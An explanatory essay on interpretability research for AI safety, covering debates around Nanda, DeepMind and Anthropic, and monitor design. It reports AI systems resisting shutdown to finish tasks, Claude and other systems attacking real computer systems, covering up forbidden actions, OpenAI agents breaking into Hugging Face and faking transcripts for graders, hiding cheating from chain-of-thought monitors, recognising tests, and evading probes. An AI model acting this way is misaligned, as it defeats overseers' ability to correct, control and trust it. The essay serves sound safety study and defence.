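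When researchers do know which concept they are looking for, they get a noisy version of it. For example, the direction they identify for refusal is the true one "plus a bunch of jitter", as Nanda put it. That is good enough for predicting whether a model will refuse, but not for very precise work.

Models also do many things in parallel. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact. But the word "Jordan" alone probably also makes "basketball" more likely, as does basketball being a common sport. Something else keeps the answer in English. A full explanation would have to cover all of these influences. Nanda compared having one to knowing someone's mind so well that you could say he was talking 1% faster because he had slept half an hour less than usual.

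Researchers also often can't check whether a deception detector is right, because they don't know why a model said something false. The model may be lying, honestly mistaken, or following a rule of thumb without any view on the matter. Experiments that change a model's internals help, but more than one explanation can fit the results. David Bau's research group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked how to get to the tower, it gave directions to Rome. The edit appeared to have replaced one stored fact with another, but later work suggested that it was overriding the old fact instead. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome".

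Finally, the deception could be in whatever researchers fail to explain. A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if you understood 99.9% of a model, you could run only that part. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that as far as he knew, no published explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda added that an approximation can include things its makers have not understood, and that many pieces that make sense individually might combine into something that doesn't. The proposal is sound if "understand" is defined strictly enough, but researchers were nowhere near 99.9%.

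Nanda was not very confident in this forecast. He said he could not predict what would happen if large numbers of human-level AI systems worked on interpretability, and he thought they might well start doing so before anyone built superintelligence.

### From an incredibly big deal to a medium one

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". This does not necessarily mean he values the field less. With invented numbers, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 both have an expected value of 5. Wiblin's summary of the episode described the most ambitious vision as "probably dead", but Nanda said his own view might be wrong and that some researchers should keep pursuing that vision, though fewer than at the time.

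In his post, he also argued that no method, including interpretability, can guarantee that a neural network will never deceive, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular human will never betray them. He accused people of applying a double standard when they reject behavioural tests as imperfect but assume that interpretability has no equally deep problems.

This is a fair answer to anyone who would drop interpretability because it offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that all the imperfect methods together are good enough, as Nanda accepted. For superintelligence, he saw three options: not building it, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or taking the risk of deploying it without fully reliable safeguards.

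### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Nanda proposed combining many imperfect methods. This helps less if the methods fail on the same cases.

Suppose a company runs three checks on an AI system and raises an alarm if any of them detects something. Each check misses 20% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given case is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 8 in every 1,000 dangerous cases get through. If all three checks miss the same cases, 200 in every 1,000 get through, the same as with one check.

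A less accurate method can therefore be the better addition. Imagine that the company already has a language model that reads the system's chain of thought and misses 200 of 1,000 dangerous cases. It can afford one more check:

- A better text reader misses only 100 cases, but the first reader misses all of those too. With both in place, 100 cases get through.
- A probe misses 400 cases, but its failures are independent of the first reader's. It misses 40% of the 200 that the reader missed, so 80 get through.

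The probe is four times as likely as the better text reader to miss a case, but the company is still safer with the probe.

It is hard to know whether real failures are independent. Nanda gave some reasons to hope they are. A probe can read activations early in the model, before the model has had much chance to work out that it should hide something. He thought that if he were planning to escape from a locked room, a good brain scan would be harder to fool than a person reading his notebook over his shoulder. But developers can destroy this advantage by training a model until a deception probe stops reacting. The model may then have become honest, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Similarly, when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to stop mentioning cheating in its chain of thought, it often kept cheating on its tasks without mentioning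 it.

How a company combines its checks also matters. Nanda suggested running a cheap probe on everything and sending only the most suspicious 1% to an expensive monitor, which would cut the cost of monitoring about a hundredfold. The company would then catch a dangerous case only if the probe *and* the monitor both detected it. If each independently missed 20% of dangerous cases, the two together would miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, compared with 4% if both ran on everything and a flag from either was enough. The saving may still be worth it, since a company that cannot afford to run the monitor on everything might otherwise not run it at all. Running every check on everything also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases, together they flag almost 3%.

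A researcher in AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are scheming, raised a different objection in a comment on Nanda's post. He had been "dismayed" for years by how heavily safety strategies relied on interpretability. Besides detecting a deceptive model, he wrote, a company might need to convince other people that the model is deceptive, or use it safely while knowing that it schemes. He thought it wasn't obvious that interpretability would help much with either of these.

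### Three kinds of work, and a model that would not shut down

Nanda sorts the field's work by risk and reward. Applied interpretability is low-risk and low-reward. It uses tools such as probes on problems companies have today, especially cheap monitoring for misuse. In the second episode of his 80,000 Hours interview, he defended safety work that also makes products better, because the aim of safety is a model that does what people want. Ambitious reverse engineering is high-risk and high-reward. He places model biology between the two. It studies a model's higher-level traits, such as whether it has goals or why it did something strange. He argued that the field's tools suit these questions because an approximate answer is often good enough.

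Nanda's main example of model biology began with a report from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. People who worry about AI have long predicted that models would try to preserve themselves, and Nanda thought this might be a real case. His colleague Sen Rajamanoharan investigated, and their Google DeepMind team published the results in July as *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

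In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed could never submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
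|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The strict definition behind the 7% figure also counted trying to save its work first as a failure, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. Rajamanoharan read the model's chains of thought to find out why it failed to comply. It reasoned that it had to complete the maths task, or at least avoid losing its progress, and it sometimes considered whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team then tested this explanation by clarifying the instructions. The new instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini,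 with no resistance in 500 runs.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but left open that models might have a mild preference for survival. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Palisade's own clearer instructions had not eliminated resistance, and they worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind tested them in its set-up. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) that several sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete their task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing instructions.

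A commenter on the study argued that the finding should not reassure anyone. The old worry was that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Gemini reasoned this way. Explicit instructions can block particular actions of this kind, but developers cannot list them all. Nanda replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency to seek self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no additional evidence of such a tendency. He seems right about the experiment, but the commenter has a point about safety, since a more capable model could conclude from many different tasks that it should avoid shutdown.

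In this study, the team read the chain of thought and varied the prompts, without needing to look at the model's activations. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". The study supports his case for investigating strange behaviour with the simplest method that works, but gives little reason to fund tools that examine a model's internals.

### Useful now or useful later

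Potts, who is optimistic about the field, made the most damaging concession about safety. He thought interpretability had "not really come close" to achieving its goal there, and that the safety gains so far seemed to come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. He answered most sceptics, though, with examples of analysis that had improved models. For instance, researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped make very long prompts possible. Potts counted a good deal of informal analysis as interpretability, which makes it easier to argue that interpretability has improved models.

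Potts's example was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a probe. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term, and also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term for when those tests began to fail.

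Nanda was more positive about the present, mainly because of probes. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that probes could detect serious misuse of frontier models, such as attempts to get help with bioweapons. Detecting misuse contributes to safety, but it is a different problem from noticing a bad trait that nobody had thought to look for, as with GPT-4o.

Some of Nanda's colleagues think asking for results now is a mistake, because a method could do worse than probes this year, match them next year and be far better the year after. Nanda replied that a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful already. He said their view was unfalsifiable but might be true. He had more sympathy for people who expect ambitious research to keep producing useful tools along the way, as it had with SAEs.

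Wiblin raised the opposite worry, that the results would come too late. Interpretability researchers study existing models, and if AI begins to speed up AI research, each new model could be quite different from the last. Nanda thought interpretability might keep up better than most fields. Its projects often involve writing small new programs, which AI coding assistants do well, and they need comparatively little computing power, which he expected to become the main bottleneck. But he worried that a misaligned AI might sabotage the research, which is easier when assessing the results takes human judgement. He rated interpretability "medium" in this respect.

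### Advice to newcomers

Amodei had called 2025 an ideal time to join the field and said it needed many more independent and academic researchers. Nanda also wanted more talented people, but he thought interpretability already attracted too large a share of those going into AI safety. It attracts them because the subject is fascinating, beginners can start without much computing power, and the teaching materials are better than in newer areas such as AI control. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was appealing largely to people outside safety, such as neuroscientists, while Nanda was thinking about how to distribute people who had already chosen to work on safety.

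He advised anyone without a strong preference to go into a more neglected area. His own career lends some support to this. He told 80,000 Hours that much of his success was luck, and that he had joined interpretability when it was tiny. He said people in a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

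Nanda thinks personal fit can outweigh neglectedness. He likes problems that give quick feedback and thinks he would be much less effective in another field, even leaving aside what he has learned in interpretability. Wiblin doubted that many beginners could be much better suited to interpretability than to neighbouring fields. Nanda admitted that he had no trial data, only impressions from supervising about 50 people, and that differences in fit were clearest among the very best. He recommended trying several areas and applying widely. He did not want someone who would do solid work in interpretability to apply only for jobs in control, fall just short, and end up in neither field.

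## DeepMind's new way of working and the responses to it

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven members of his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which turned his argument into advice for other researchers. They announced that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that need solving before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They called this pragmatic interpretability. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were giving up, explaining that they had given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AGI go well.

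A typical project has four steps:

1. Name a safety goal, which the team calls a North Star. An example is finding out whether a model is scheming.
2. Choose a proxy task. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers need an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward it. A good proxy is one where success would really change their minds about how close the goal is.
3. Spend a few days on the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering vectors. Design something new only if these fail.
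4. Keep checking that the proxy still tracks the goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark and miss every strategic lie.

Researchers may also start with open exploration, but only for a fixed time. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. When the time is up, they have to show that what they learned helps with an objective task, which can be as simple as correctly predicting the result of an experiment. If they can't, they may extend the time once.

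The team adopted these rules partly because it regretted spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' approximation scores. It felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would be useful. It now favours goals it can meet with an incomplete explanation, such as trying to establish whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

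The team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic put the model in scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. According to James Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios but said in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test.

Finding zero failures was therefore weak evidence that the model behaved well. There were fewer than 20 runs in which it stated no suspicion, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%. That is higher than the rate for the model's predecessor, which had misbehaved in about 11% of runs.

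Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for directions that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Some were simple, such as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions while it ran, and it mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of runs, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

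In DeepMind's terms, the goal was to keep safety tests informative when models can recognise them, and the proxy task was to suppress that recognition in one current model. More realistic tests were the obvious alternative, but the model could detect AI-written text, which ruled out most easy ways of producing them. SAEs did not beat plain steering vectors, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have predicted that they would help. The proxy also needs checking, because a direction that separates fiction from reality may differ slightly from one that separates tests from real use.

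The audit shows that a method that needs few resources can make a broken test informative again. The 8% misbehaviour rate comes from the settings with the largest effect, in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The vectors might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause the misbehaviour they seemed to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this but call it an important possibility to check. The comparison with random directions does not rule it out, because a random direction is unlikely to contain such concepts.

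The two companies also describe the model's motives differently. According to DeepMind's post, the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Henry reports that Anthropic thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model would behave when it saw no sign of a test.

Under the DeepMind team's own classification, this work was not interpretability, because it used the model's activations to control the model rather than to understand it. The team now defines its field as any work that involves understanding a model or working with its internals. The example is therefore a good argument for giving safety teams access to activations, but a much weaker one for trying to explain what a model computes.

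### Curiosity and breakthroughs

The longest objection came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on the post. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. He thought a rule of considering only plans that produce benefits within ten years would have made things worse. Ngo also thought that much of AI safety had settled for reducing risk a little at a time. "Man, everyone sure seems to have given up," he wrote, though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of the work he had in mind.

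Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at DeepMind, replied that some people do believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had wanted to understand cognition, and that with deep learning, researchers put this aim on hold to pursue measurable scores. He admitted that such a story is easy to construct afterwards.

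The team had anticipated part of the objection. It accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries and wanted some of the field to do it, though its members disagreed about how much. It claimed only that curiosity-driven work is over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably choose something more practical. But the team also said it had trouble telling whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded, so its advice depends on an impression of what other people are doing. Ngo's examples are also limited, because Newton and Darwin succeeded and their cases don't show how many equally curious people found nothing useful.

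### Proxies that drift and methods that fall between two aims

Another worry is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimize for it. DeepMind's answer is the fourth step, in which researchers attack their own results and change the proxy when it fails. This works if they can notice that the proxy has failed, which is hardest for deception because they often cannot check whether a detector is right.

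Lindsey's team uses objective tasks more sparingly. He told the DeepMind researchers that such tasks are useful as a final check but not very helpful during research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team starts with an odd behaviour and tries every tool on it until the cause becomes clear. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call the team unusually successful at exploratory work, but do not expect that most researchers could copy it.

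*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the practice of keeping interpretability tools but judging them by a practical score "quietly broken." If only the score matters, researchers have no reason to prefer tools that look inside the model, and if understanding matters, the score may not measure it.

DeepMind largely accepts the first half of this. It tells researchers to use whatever works, including methods that don't use the model's activations, and says it does not care whether the result counts as mechanistic interpretability. It responds to the second half by saying that a proxy task can measure understanding. In the 2025 auditing game, teams could succeed only by finding out what goal the model had. This is a fair reply when the answer is known in advance, as the organisers of such a game can arrange, but the developer of a new model has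 no known answer to check against.

### The case for full understanding

Within a week of DeepMind's post, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He gave two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. The first is that a model's behaviour often fits more than one explanation, so it may not reveal whether the model is scheming. Gao compared behavioural experiments to finding a bug by having a program print a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know about. The second is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

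Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work has no objective measures of success. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and check whether the model still performs well, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the strictest. To Gao this means there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it also means that full understanding is a long way off.

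Gao's main technical result is that models trained with most of their connections absent have much smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the neurons. In the new models, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher could often understand the whole circuit in a day.

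The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Gao's team built models that are easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique can extend to existing models. He also reports that neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. He next aims to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

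One commenter doubted that the aim makes sense. To be certain of even one answer about a large model, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and no person can hold all that detail in mind. Less certain answers are also hard to get, because when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, making the disabled part look unimportant. The commenter still wanted ambitious projects in the portfolio, since they may produce new tools and may carry over better to future systems.

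Another commenter made probably the best argument for ambitious work. Developers who optimise against a simple detector risk training models to evade it, whereas a deep understanding of the model might be harder to fool and might let them correct the cause of a problem. This is plausible, but nobody has yet understood a large model well enough to test it.

### Are neurons readable after all?

The ambitious side got its most surprising news in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata worked with Olah on image models and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that they misinterpreted their best example, a car detector whose concept seemed to spread over several dog neurons. They thought later layers recovered the car from those neurons. He now says that nothing in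 the network reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example.

He blames the unreadable neurons in that network on flaws in its design. After making ordinary improvements, with the network's size and training data unchanged, he found 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently mixed neurons had started with a single idea and extended to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

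If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without an SAE and avoid losing the information an SAE discards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some independent support. Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme run by Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

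Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in a layer's selected parts raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest, so a researcher would still have much more to read.

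Nanda's objections from 2025 still apply to all of this, because deception could be in the 2 to 4% of poles left unexplained, or could arise from many neurons that each make sense on their own.

The practical results so far look similar to earlier ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAEs had been.

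### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, whose chief executive had hoped in 2025 to detect most model problems by 2027, also moved toward practical work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This had proved difficult, and over the previous year the team had shifted substantially toward research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

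Lindsey's reasons come from how models now behave. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to work out why and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation influenced the decision. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will shape later models. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training, but describes this at several levels, not only in terms of small components.

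This brings the two largest company teams closer together, although Anthropic's reasons differ from DeepMind's. Nanda's team changed its approach mainly because it doubted that complete explanations were achievable and saw better uses for its skills. Lindsey puts more weight on the growing need to read activations, because the main alternative is getting worse.

### Written reasoning becomes less informative

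That alternative is the chain of thought. In July 2025 Nanda guessed that it would remain useful for safety for another one to three years. By December 2026 several groups were reporting a decline in its usefulness. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

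Chain-of-thought monitoring can weaken and still be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running. So Nanda's guess has held up so far, and in this case OpenAI's failure to use a working monitor mattered more than any limit of the method.

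The same incident shows why a second source of evidence would help. The evaluation organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. METR found successful small-scale fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and that METR could not run the main model again.

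### Tools that turn activations into text

Anthropic now hopes to improve monitoring largely with tools that describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second uses only that description to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

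As with SAEs, the score measures reconstruction, not what the researchers want. Training does not explicitly reward accurate or even readable descriptions. In principle, the first model could write "formal tone" whenever the activations contain something else that usually accompanies formal writing. The second model could still rebuild the activations, but a human reader would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

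The results are promising for audits. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Reading the transcripts would not have caught these cases, though it had caught test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the misaligned model's training data, which semantic search requires.

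Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a simple calculation at each layer to list concepts that the model represents but may not write down. It averages measurements from many positions in many texts, and some measurements are so noisy that they corrupt the result. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations, discarding the groups that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. The new version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though a concept's absence from the list still does not prove that the model isn't using it.

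Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Plain probes still need the least extra computation on deployed models, because they read activations the model has already computed. But they can be evaded. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attack required either access to the probe or control over the model's training, which ordinary users don't have.
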